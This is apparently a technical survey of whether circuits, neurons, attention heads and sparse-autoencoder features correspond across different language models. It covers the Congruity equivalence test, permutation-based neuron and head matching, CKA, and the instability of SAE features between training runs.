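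Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first successful copy of a model and imposed them on the copy saved just before it. This recovered most of the performance, so the missing attention patterns had limited the earlier copy. For the repeated sequence, the model needed both a previous-token head and a head that copies.

Both findings can be true, because Trott recorded the strongest 1-back head in each model, which may not be the head that a particular task uses. A circuit also needs all its parts, so one part can appear at the expected time while the whole circuit forms much later or not at all. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, report more regular timing for heads that may help with ambiguous words, but their main comparison covers only two models, Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M.

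Trott's study does not test the functional axis, as he acknowledges. He measured where the heads attend but did not ablate them to see whether the model uses the information at those positions. All 36 models were also trained on the same data, which may explain their common schedule.

### Two versions of Euclid's algorithm

Even if researchers had tested function, they would still need to say when two components or circuits compute something in the same way. This is hard to define even for programs that people wrote and can read. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) discusses two versions of Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. One repeatedly replaces the larger number with the remainder after dividing it by the smaller. For 48 and 18, this produces 12, then 6, and stops because 6 divides 12. The other repeatedly subtracts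 the smaller number from the larger, which produces 30, 12 and 6.

People can reasonably disagree about whether a program that divides and one that subtracts repeatedly use the same algorithm. If a machine performs each division by repeated subtraction, the difference disappears. Blass and colleagues describe chains of programs in which each program differs trivially from the next, but the first and last are clearly different algorithms. They argue that no precise rule can sort programs into "same" and "different" as people use those words, partly because the answer depends on what someone wants the algorithm for.

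Researchers who compare circuits have to choose a level of detail. If two language models both find the repeated name in a prompt and output the other name, their circuits count as the same at that level, even though one might detect the repetition by matching tokens and the other by counting names.

### Equivalent explanations

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines when two explanations are equivalent, given a chosen level of detail. Sun and Toneva call a network an implementation of an explanation if the explanation correctly describes how the network does the task. Two explanations are equivalent if every implementation of one also implements the other. They prove that the level of detail has to stay fixed. Otherwise any two networks with identical outputs would count as equivalent, because a single step from input to output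 could describe both.

The definition compares explanations, which are in words or symbols, by comparing the networks that implement them. Because network activity consists of numbers, the difference between two explanations can be a matter of degree. Each implementation of either explanation is some distance from the nearest implementation of the other, and the largest of these distances is the distance between the explanations.

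It also means researchers could, in principle, find out whether two networks work the same way before they know how either one works. A reliable test of equivalence would therefore let them check the bridging assumption directly instead of guessing how likely it is. The test would not show that the explanation of A is correct, and Sun and Toneva acknowledge that equivalence alone can't identify the algorithm.

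### The Congruity algorithm

Nobody can list every implementation of an explanation, so Sun and Toneva compare samples. The intuition, from their conference slides, is that if two models work in the same way, suitable changes to one can make its representations look like the other's. Their algorithm, Congruity, compares networks A and B as follows.

1. Find components in each network that make no difference to its behaviour on the task.
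2. Alter those components to produce variants. Since the altered parts don't matter for the task, each variant should still implement the same explanation as its original. Take two variants of A, called A1 and A2, and two of B, called B1 and B2.
3. Run the variants on the same inputs and record their hidden activations. To measure the distance between two variants, find the linear conversion that best turns one set of activations into the other and see how much error remains. Do this in both directions and keep the larger error.
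4. Check whether A1 is at least as close to A2 as it is to B1. Then check whether B1 is at least as close to B2 as it is to A1.
5. Repeat with new variants. Let p_A be the share of rounds in which A1 passes its check, and p_B the share in which B1 does. The score is 1 − |p_A + p_B − 1|.

If variants of A and B are impossible to tell apart, A1 is as likely to be closer to B1 as to A2, so both shares are about one half and the score is 1. If variants of A are always closer to each other than to variants of B, and vice versa, both shares are 1 and the score is 0.

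The formula also gives a perfect score of 1 when p_A is 1 and p_B is 0, even though the two sets of variants can then be easy to tell apart. For example, suppose the variants of A are nearly identical, while those of B are scattered in all directions around them. Each variant of A is then closest to its sibling, but each variant of B is closer to A than to its own sibling. Reporting p_A and p_B separately would reveal such cases.

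### Six solutions to a known problem

Sun and Toneva first tried Congruity on networks whose algorithms they had chosen. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions in a programming language whose programs compile into transformers. Four sort the list and then check it, for instance by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. One of these replaces each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any two counts are equal.

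For each solution, they then trained 100 variants to preserve its causal structure. The variants had two to six layers and two to eight heads per layer, and all were at least 96% accurate. Pairs of variants with the same solution had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting solutions, and 0.01 between a sorting solution and one that looks for duplicates.

This is good evidence that the score can detect when networks that give nearly the same answers use different algorithms. The variants' architectures differed a great deal, so the score wasn't simply detecting a shared design. The 0.43 is harder to interpret because the four solutions share a sorting step but differ in what follows. Whether they count as one algorithm or four depends on the level of detail, as with Euclid's method.

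### GPT-2 and Pythia on indirect object identification

The second test used trained language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium share one IOI circuit and that the Pythia models share another. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of heads outside the known circuit with the same heads' outputs on a sentence with the two names swapped. They then compared activations on 200 IOI sentences. Average congruity was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

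The pattern agrees with the earlier studies, with some exceptions. Pythia-160M was unusually congruent with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but suggest that the name-moving heads in these models may have similar representations. They also conclude that Pythia-2.8B is equivalent to Pythia-160M on this task, so researchers could study the small model and apply the explanation to the large one.

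The scores may not reflect the IOI algorithm. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and architectural details, which could make their activations differ on any task. Sun and Toneva don't report a control for this, such as comparing the two families on a task they solve in the same way. A low score on that task would mean that the score measures differences between the families rather than between their algorithms.

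The high scores within families are also puzzling. Two variants of Pythia-160M share all their weights and differ only in the heads whose outputs the researchers replaced, while Pythia-2.8B is a much larger model from a separate training run. One would expect a variant of either model to be closer to another variant of the same model than to a variant of the other almost every time, which would put the score near 0. Perhaps replacing the unused heads' outputs changes the activations as much as switching models does, or perhaps p_A and p_B are far apart, as in the example of the scattered variants. The published averages can't show which explanation is right, because each score combines p_A and p_B.

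A third experiment shows how hard it is to compare scores between set-ups. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it labels words by part of speech. The congruity between these two different tasks was 0.48, slightly higher than between two solutions to the same sorting problem.

### The upper and lower bounds

Sun and Toneva support the algorithm with two mathematical results, which they describe as showing that similar representations are sufficient and necessary for equivalence. One, an upper bound, limits the distance between two explanations to the sum of how much the implementations of each explanation can vary, how different the two networks' representations are, and several allowances for error. If all of these are small, the explanations must be nearly equivalent.

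The variation among an explanation's implementations, which Sun and Toneva call its interpretive compression, is rarely small. A more abstract explanation specifies less, so it has more implementations, and they can differ more from each other. "Find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other" would fit a huge range of networks. The upper bound is tightest for an explanation that specifies nearly every weight, the kind researchers find least useful. Even the variants in the sorting experiment had "substantial interpretive compression", according to the paper's appendix, because the larger ones contained many parts the task did not need.

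The lower bound should do the opposite, and show that networks with different enough representations must have different explanations. In simplified notation,

distance between explanations ≥ (r − s) / (L + 1)

where r is the difference between the representations, s is the total of the allowances for error, and L measures how strongly a change in the circuit can affect the representations. The bound is informative only if r is greater than s.

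Under the paper's own assumptions, r never exceeds s. One of the allowances in s covers any difference between the two networks' outputs. The others cover the error in linearly converting each layer's activations into the network's output, and the output back into activations. A lemma in the appendix combines these steps by converting A's activations into A's output, which is close to B's output, and then converting that into B's activations. The total error is at most s, so r can't be larger than s. The right-hand side of the bound is therefore zero or negative, and every distance satisfies it. Different representations may still be a useful sign of different algorithms, as they were in the sorting experiment, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

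The same linear conversions weaken the upper bound for real language models. The allowances are small only if the answer can be read linearly from every layer's activations and those activations can be reconstructed from the answer. An early layer of GPT-2 small has not yet computed which name to output, so at least one of these conversions is likely to be inaccurate. Sun and Toneva note that linear comparison may suit some representations poorly, and suggest more flexible methods for future work.

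### Which components are unimportant?

Congruity also depends on the list of unimportant components used in its first step. For IOI, Sun and Toneva took this list from published circuits, so a mistake in those circuits would carry over into the scores. They point out that the algorithm can work without a complete circuit, as long as researchers can find components to remove one at a time without changing the model's behaviour.

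A test that removes one head at a time could easily class the backup heads in GPT-2 small as unimportant, because they do little until the Name Mover Heads stop working. A variant of the model with altered backup heads would still answer ordinary IOI sentences correctly, but it might fail if someone ablated the Name Mover Heads. Whether it implements the same explanation depends on whether the explanation includes the backup heads. Wang and colleagues' two candidate circuits differ on this point, among others, so researchers would have to choose between them before running the comparison.

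## How is the counterpart of a neuron or attention head found in another network?

The numbering of neurons and attention heads is arbitrary, so researchers have to find counterparts by comparing what the components do or how the weights connect them.

### Permutation symmetry

In a layer that computes z = σ(Wx + b), x is the input, each row of W holds one neuron's incoming weights, b holds one constant per neuron, and σ is a function applied separately to each neuron's sum. The next layer multiplies z by its own weights V.

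A permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere, can reorder the neurons. The incoming weights W become PW and the constants b become Pb, so the layer outputs Pz, the same numbers as z in a new order. If the next layer's weights V also change to VPᵀ, that layer computes VPᵀPz, which equals Vz because Pᵀ undoes the reordering. The network's output is therefore the same for every input.

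A layer of 512 neurons has about 10^1166 possible orderings. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) count about 10^3498 equivalent versions of a network with three such layers, and 10^55109 of ResNet50, a common image network. The random seed alone determines which version training produces. A network and a copy of it with the neurons shuffled would look unrelated if compared weight by weight.

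Any comparison therefore needs something that both networks share. The most obvious candidate is their input.

### Best match and one-to-one assignment

Researchers run both networks on the same images or text and record the neurons' activations. They usually measure the similarity of neuron i in A and neuron j in B by their correlation:

ρ(i, j) = average of (a_i − μ_i)(b_j − μ_j) / (σ_i σ_j)

Here a_i and b_j are the two activations on the same input, μ is a neuron's mean activation, and σ is now its standard deviation. A correlation of 1 means the two neurons rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Scale doesn't affect the correlation, so a neuron can match another whose activations are always twice as large.

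Suppose each network has three neurons, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The simplest rule, best match, pairs each neuron in A with the neuron in B that has the highest correlation with it. A1 and A2 are both paired with B1, and A3 with B3, for a total correlation of 2.15. One-to-one assignment finds the pairing with the highest total in which no two neurons share a partner. It pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.05. A1 gets its second-best match because pairing it with B1 would leave A2 with a correlation of 0.20 at best. The best-match total can never be lower than the one-to-one total, because best match maximizes the same sum without the restriction on sharing. Trying every pairing is impossible in a large layer, but standard algorithms find the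 best one-to-one pairing quickly.

If A has two copies of a neuron that B has only once, it makes sense for both copies to have that neuron as their best match. But if the explanation of A's circuit gives A1 and A2 different roles and both match B1, that is a warning sign, because B may not have separate components for those roles. Best match can also give different answers depending on which network the researcher starts from. For example, B2's best match is A1, but A1's best match is B1. Only two pairs, A1 with B1 and A3 with B3, are mutual best matches.

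Both rules pair A3 with B3, although their correlation is only 0.40. The rules match a neuron even when it has no real counterpart, so researchers have to decide how high a correlation must be to count as a match.

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues applied both rules to four image networks similar to AlexNet, which they trained on ImageNet from different seeds. All four classified about 59% of images correctly. In the first layer, the two rules chose the same partner for most neurons. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggested that one network might use six neurons for faces and another only five, so one-to-one matching would leave the sixth with an almost unrelated partner.

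They also counted the neurons in one network that had no match above 0.5 in another:

| Layer | Neurons with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

Even with the same architecture and data, most neurons beyond the second layer had no close counterpart in the other network. The other network could still have contained the same information. Li and colleagues also predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty for using many of them. Each prediction needed an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In the deeper layers the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues did not fully understand why.

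*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) developed a theory of matches between groups of neurons. It defines a "simple match" as two matching groups of neurons, one from each network, that cannot be split into smaller matching groups. The networks agree neuron by neuron if most simple matches have one neuron on each side, and they differ at least in the details if all simple matches are large.

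### Universal neurons and the null baseline

The highest of many correlations is often fairly high even if no real counterpart exists. Researchers therefore need a null baseline, the similarity their method gives when there is no real correspondence.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues built such a baseline for language models. They took five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different seeds, and compared each of the 98,304 neurons in one copy with every neuron in the other four, over 100 million tokens of text. They then repeated the comparison after replacing the neurons in each layer of the other copies with random mixtures of those neurons. A mixed layer still contains much the same information, but its individual elements have no specialised roles. They defined a neuron's excess correlation as

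excess(i) = average over the other copies of (highest ρ with a real neuron − highest ρ with a random mixture)

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" calls a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though it acknowledges that no threshold is principled. Just over 1% of neurons passed in GPT-2 medium (1,253 neurons) and Pythia-160M, and 4.16% passed in GPT-2 small. The models compared with each other differed only in their random seeds, so models with different data or architectures would probably have even fewer matches.

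The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Most were inactive on most text and fired strongly for something specific, such as a comma in the previous token or medical text. Eighteen of the 26 letters each had a universal neuron that responded to it. Many universal neurons also had near-duplicates in the same model, so it may not make sense to look for a single counterpart. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these near-duplicates may respond alike to common features but differently to rare ones. The same could be true of matched neurons in different models, because rare inputs have little effect on a correlation.

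The baseline shows whether a match depends on the individual neuron. If a neuron in A correlates just as well with random mixtures of B's neurons, B may well represent the feature without having a neuron for it. The small share of universal neurons therefore doesn't estimate how many features the models share.

### Matching by weights

Researchers can also match neurons by comparing their weights, without running the networks. In the first layer of an image network, each weight multiplies a particular pixel, so two neurons with similar weights compute similar things. In the second layer, each weight multiplies the output of a first-layer neuron, so researchers can compare these weights only after matching the first layer. But the second layer's weights are also evidence about how to match the first, so ideally researchers would match all the layers together.

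Ainsworth and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Their approximate method keeps the order fixed in every layer but one, finds the best one-to-one assignment for that layer, and repeats this for other layers until the assignments stop changing. It takes between seconds and a few minutes, but may find a good match rather than the best one.

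Attention heads need a different comparison because their weight matrices act in pairs. In the simplest case, a head's query weights W_Q and key weights W_K affect its attention pattern only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. The value and output weights, which read and write information, also act only as a product. Researchers therefore compare the products and treat two heads as similar if both products are close.

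Matching attention heads by the product W_Q W_Kᵀ is less reliable in models with rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) show in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that in these models, changing the query and key weights can change what a head does even if W_Q W_Kᵀ stays the same. Two heads with the same product can therefore attend differently to distant tokens. Their method still uses this product to pair heads in models with and without rotary encoding.

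The products also describe how a head acts on the residual stream, whose coordinates are partly arbitrary too. In many transformers, rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves the output unchanged. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) therefore match the heads and neurons and also estimate a rotation that aligns the two networks' streams.

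Nobody knows the correct pairing of neurons or attention heads between two trained networks, A and B, so researchers test a proposed pairing indirectly. They reorder B to match A, then average the two networks' weights. If the matched parts have the same function, the averaged network should still work. The usual measure is the loss barrier, which is how far the error rises above the level expected from the two original networks as the weights move in a straight line from A to the reordered B.

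Theus and colleagues trained two small GPT-2-style models from scratch and measured the barrier under several kinds of alignment:

| Alignment | Loss barrier |
|---|---|
| None | 4.35 |
| Matching by activations | 4.04 |
| Matching by weights | 1.57 |
| Matching by weights, then further training of the alignment | 0.41 |

The last step mainly adjusted the rotation of the residual stream and left the pairing of heads and neurons almost unchanged. Almost the same pairs therefore produced barriers of 1.57 and 0.41, so a high barrier doesn't prove that the pairs are wrong.

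Tran and colleagues checked the pairing of heads more directly. They used small models with four heads per layer, which let them try all 24 possible orderings. On average, their method eliminated more than 95% of the gap between no alignment and the best ordering. But the copies differed only in their first attention layer, which Tran and colleagues had retrained while keeping everything else fixed. The residual stream entering that layer was therefore the same in both copies, which makes matching easier. When they retrained whole models on large datasets, none of the alignments they tried removed the barrier. They point out that it is generally impossible to prove a weight match is the best possible. If the search fails, the networks may differ, or the search may have missed a better match.

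Researchers can avoid some of these problems by describing a component's weights in terms that mean the same thing in every model. Gurnee and colleagues used the vocabulary, calculating how much each neuron's output weights raise or lower the score of every possible next token. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, neurons that promote a set of related tokens, such as years, became common in the layers after the halfway point. Near the end, neurons that suppress such sets largely replaced them. This method compares populations of neurons, so it doesn't require pairing individual ones.

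It may also be possible to match heads by their connections. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) measures how much the directions one head writes to overlap with those a later head reads from. Both heads use the same residual stream, so their directions can be compared without alignment. In GPT-2 small, the strongest overlaps include one from an S-Inhibition Head to a Name Mover Head, as the IOI explanation predicts. The paper also studies two other language models, but does not match heads across models. A next step would be to look for the same pattern of connections in each model.

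### Attention heads in retrained language models

Researchers can also compare attention heads across models by their attention patterns. For a prompt of n tokens, a head's attention pattern is an n-by-n table in which each row shows how one token divides its attention among itself and the tokens before it. The rows and columns stand for positions in the prompt, so researchers can compare the patterns of two models entry by entry.

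Bali and colleagues used this to measure a head's stability, meaning how reliably similar heads appear when the model is retrained from other seeds. They calculate it as follows for a head h in one copy of a model.

1. For each prompt p, compare h's attention pattern A_h(p) with the pattern A_g(p) of a head g in the same layer of another copy. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two patterns are the same and 0 if they don't overlap at all.
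2. Average the result over all the prompts.
3. Repeat this for every head in that layer of the other copy, and keep the highest average.
4. Average these highest values over all the other copies.

With N copies and |P| prompts, the stability of h is

S(h) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ over other copies of max over g of [1/|P| × Σ over p of cos(A_h(p), A_g(p))]

This is a best-match rule, so several heads can share the same partner.

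Bali and colleagues tested 26 configurations, with 2 to 12 layers and 8 to 16 heads per layer. Some had only attention, with no neuron blocks. They trained five copies of each of the two 12-layer configurations, which are the size of GPT-2 small, and 50 copies of each of the others. The main tests used 100 short prompts.

The early and late layers were usually the most stable. In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. In all the eight- and twelve-layer models, the least stable layer was near the middle, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger than in shallower models. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores slightly, but the middle layers remained the least stable.

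Bali and colleagues report no null baseline, so it is hard to tell how low 0.70 is. Attention weights are never negative, so even heads with quite different roles can get a fairly high score. For example, one head might attend only to the current token, while another spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones. On a 20-token prompt, their patterns have a cosine similarity of 0.42. Attention heads also often put nearly all their attention on the first token when they have little to contribute, and two heads doing this have similar patterns even if they behave differently the rest of the time.

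The baseline probably varies between layers too. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the same layer of one model resemble each other more in early and late layers than in the middle. A head in an early layer could therefore have a good match in another model even if training had produced no specific counterpart for it. Subtracting the similarity between a head and the other heads in its layer would help to show how much of the dip in the middle layers is real instability.

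Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Bali and colleagues attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens in longer prompts, but some of the drop may come from the measure itself. The two heads in the example above score 0.68 on a five-token prompt and 0.30 on a 50-token one, although neither head's behaviour changes.

Bali and colleagues tested whether unstable heads matter by ablating each head (setting its output to zero) and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. In later layers, the less stable heads tended to be more important than the other heads in the same layer. If this holds generally, some of the heads that researchers most want to explain will be the hardest to find in a second model. But the correlations were small and noisy, and each was calculated from only the 8 to 16 heads in a layer. Ablating one head at a time also underestimates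 the importance of any head whose function another head can take over.

Weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step, made the heads more stable. Bali and colleagues trained each architecture with Adam, a standard training algorithm, and with AdamW, a version that applies weight decay separately from the other updates. With AdamW, stability rose clearly in the eight- and twelve-layer models and in all the attention-only models, but only a little in shallow models with neurons. The models' ability to predict text hardly changed. A universality test can therefore succeed or fail partly because of a training choice that barely affects the model's performance.

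Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, which was the reason for trying AdamW. The correlation was negative in all 18 configurations with more than two layers, though it ranged from almost zero to −0.96. Weight decay may make training more likely to arrive at the same heads. Alternatively, smaller query weights may spread attention more evenly, which would make any two attention patterns look more similar. A null baseline for each training method would help distinguish these possibilities.

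A high stability score shows only that two heads attend to the same positions. They could still copy different information from those positions. Researchers can test this by moving one head into the other model.

### Whole-layer similarity scores

Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. They used a different measure for this, centred kernel alignment (CKA), so the two sets of scores are not on the same scale. CKA compares whole layers. For each network, the researcher makes a table of how similar the layer's activations are for every pair of inputs, and adjusts it for the average activation. If K is the table for network A and L the table for network B, then

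CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs i and j. The score is 1 if the two layers treat the same inputs as similar, in the same proportions.

The tables contain no information about individual neurons. Reordering a layer's neurons leaves the CKA score at 1, which is useful, but so does any rotation that mixes them. Suppose network A has two uncorrelated neurons, x and y, with equal variance, and network B has the neurons (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. CKA is exactly 1, but each of B's neurons has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with each of A's, so neither of B's neurons is a better counterpart to x or y than the other.

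CKA can also be high when most of the neurons are unrelated, because the neurons that vary most dominate the tables. Suppose each network has one neuron that matches perfectly and varies ten times as much as the others. Each network also has ten neurons that are unrelated to one another and to anything in the other network. In the most common version of CKA, which multiplies activations to measure similarity, the score is 10,000 / 10,010, or 0.999. If a circuit uses only the ten neurons that vary less, researchers can't tell from the score whether the other network has it.

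Bali and colleagues note that CKA can also underestimate similarity if the networks differ by a transformation it doesn't allow for, such as stretching some directions more than others.

CKA is one of many ways to compare populations of neurons. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams cites a review that found well over 30. Some compare the geometry of the responses, as CKA does, while others measure how well one system's activity predicts the other's. Prediction can work in only one direction, since system A may contain everything needed to reconstruct system B's activity, along with much that B lacks. Williams recommends reporting several measures, and argues that they matter only if they lead researchers to mechanisms. For circuits, a whole-layer score could help researchers decide which layers of a 6-layer model and a 24-layer model to compare before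 they search for individual counterparts.

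## How are features that are spread over many neurons matched?

Matching neurons one by one can succeed only if each network has a single neuron for the feature. Suppose network B has one neuron for legal language, while network A represents the same feature as a direction across 100 neurons that vary equally and are uncorrelated with each other. The sum of their activations could match B's neuron perfectly, but each would have a correlation of only 1/√100, or 0.1, with B's neuron, so a neuron-by-neuron search would find no counterpart.

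Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each network to get a list of its features, then match the features on one list with those on the other.

### Matching two feature lists

An SAE takes a vector of activations h and computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z holds the activation of every feature on the list, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h from those activations. Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping most of z at zero. ReLU SAEs keep most of z at zero by penalizing the total activation, and TopK SAEs do so by keeping only the k strongest features for each token. Every feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction.

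The features are listed in an arbitrary order, so researchers have to match them across networks, as they do with neurons. They can run both networks on the same text and correlate the features' activations, which is simplest if both networks split text into the same tokens. Or they can compare the features' decoder directions by cosine similarity, which makes sense only if both networks use the same coordinates.

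In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used activations to compare Pythia-160M with Mamba, a language model of similar size that has no attention heads and instead carries a running summary of the text from token to token. They trained an SAE after every layer of both models, then found each Pythia feature's highest correlation with any Mamba feature over a million tokens. These highest correlations averaged 0.74, and more than 30% of the features had a match above 0.95. The best match was usually at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 tended to match one near layer 8 of Mamba's 24. The same comparison between the two models' neurons found almost no similarity.

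Whether 0.74 is high depends on what the method gives when the two networks are the same.

### Two SAEs trained on one network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features, and the two differed only in their random starting weights, with the same training data in the same order. They matched features one-to-one between the SAEs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features were shared. In a larger SAE trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

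Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these orphan features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a model given that description could predict fairly well when it would fire. Its assigned partner in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words.

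Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this feature by feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and calculated how often each feature from one SAE reappeared in the other 95:

p̂_i = (number of other SAEs with a decoder direction at cosine similarity ≥ 0.7 to feature i) / 95

The average was about 0.75. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two studies used different models and layers, and Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoder directions to match.

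The unstable features mattered less to GPT-2's predictions than the stable ones. Removing them from the reconstruction did little damage, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for the unstable ones being active less often. The descriptions of the unstable features also tended to be about spelling and punctuation rather than phrases or meaning.

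Much of the instability may come from features that share a small subspace. Suppose a network represents the months of the year as points on a circle. An SAE can cover the plane of that circle with many different sets of directions, and the random initialization may determine which set it learns. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different runs occupy similar subspaces, though their individual directions differ. They reproduced the effect with artificial data containing 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 ordinary features almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

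Part of the problem lies in the type of SAE:

| SAE type | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |

The most stable type of SAE reconstructs the activations least accurately. Longer training doesn't eliminate unstable features either, since their share of the TopK features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines an SAE as identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to give approximately the same features and activations, apart from their order and sign. The levelling-off suggests that more data alone won't make TopK SAEs identifiable.

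*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) argues that researchers should report how well separate runs agree, using the average similarity between matched features. This average is useful for comparing types of SAE, but it doesn't show the split that Gerasimov and colleagues found between features that nearly always reappear across runs and features that almost never do. Anyone matching a particular circuit needs to know which of these kinds of feature it contains.

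### The ceiling on comparisons between networks

If two SAEs trained on one network disagree, two SAEs trained on different networks will disagree at least as much, even if the networks work in exactly the same way. *Towards Universality* therefore measured two reference points:

| What differs from the original Pythia and its SAEs | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the SAEs' seed | 0.81 |
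| Pythia's seed and data order, and the SAEs | 0.76 |
| The architecture as well (Mamba) | 0.74 |

Retraining Pythia with the same architecture produces most of the gap between the average of 0.74 and a perfect 1. Switching from attention heads to Mamba's running summary lowered the average by only 0.02 more. This is good evidence that the two architectures represent much the same features, at least when trained on the same data, as these two were.

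Correlations are less informative for complex features. Most matches with correlations close to 1 were between features that respond to a single token, such as a particular suffix. Features with a broader theme tended to have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, often because two features responded to the same theme but more strongly in different texts. A strict threshold would therefore exclude many of the features needed to explain circuits.

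The ceiling also applies to individual features. Suppose a feature of A reappears in 40% of the SAEs trained on A. Even if B were identical to A, a single SAE trained on B would miss the feature 60% of the time, so its absence would be almost no evidence that the models differ. If researchers trained five SAEs on B and the runs were independent, all five would miss it only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the time, so its absence from all five would be stronger evidence of a difference. This doesn't help with features that almost never reappear, and researchers would do better to compare the subspaces that contain them.

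A feature's reappearance is better evidence that it is meaningful than a plausible description is, though it is not proof. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automated descriptions of those features could still score well, but the share of stable features was far smaller.

### The rotation problem

Comparing decoder directions is harder between networks than within one. The coordinates of the residual stream are partly arbitrary, so two networks can store the same features in different directions.

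Suppose A has two dimensions and represents formal language as (1, 0) and French as (0, 1). B represents the same features, but rotated by 45 degrees, so formal language is (0.71, 0.71) and French is (−0.71, 0.71). A formal text in French is (1, 1) in A and (0, 1.41) in B. An SAE trained on A would detect strong French and no formality in B's activations. If researchers first rotate B's activations back by 45 degrees, the SAE correctly detects both features.

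Researchers can estimate the rotation by running both networks on the same text and finding the rotation that brings B's activations closest to A's. A rotation in two dimensions is set by one angle, but a rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, or 130,816 for the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, May 2026) tested this on nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds. McCann trained an SAE on one copy, applied it to the others and measured the explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. The mean score ranged from 0.75 down to −2.11 depending on the layer, so at many points in the network the SAE did worse than guessing the average. With a fitted rotation, the scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

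A control in the same paper makes this recovery much less impressive. In a small transformer trained to match brackets, McCann gave the SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations it had learned from. The SAE explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the noise's variance, compared with 0.976 to 0.990 for real activations from other copies after rotation. McCann uses the control to show how badly the SAE does without a rotation. But the noise has no structure beyond its mean and covariance, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well even when none of its features has a counterpart in them. A rotation could achieve most of the recovery just by aligning the directions in which the two networks' activations vary most. The Pythia rotation was fitted on about 65,000 tokens, which is too much data for it to memorise, but it is flexible enough to align those directions.

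A better test is whether each feature fires on the same tokens in both networks. In the Pythia copies, rotation raised the average correlation between a feature's activations in the original network and in another copy from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44. Depending on the layer, between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. So the rotation recovers some of the correspondence, but much less than the reconstruction scores suggest.

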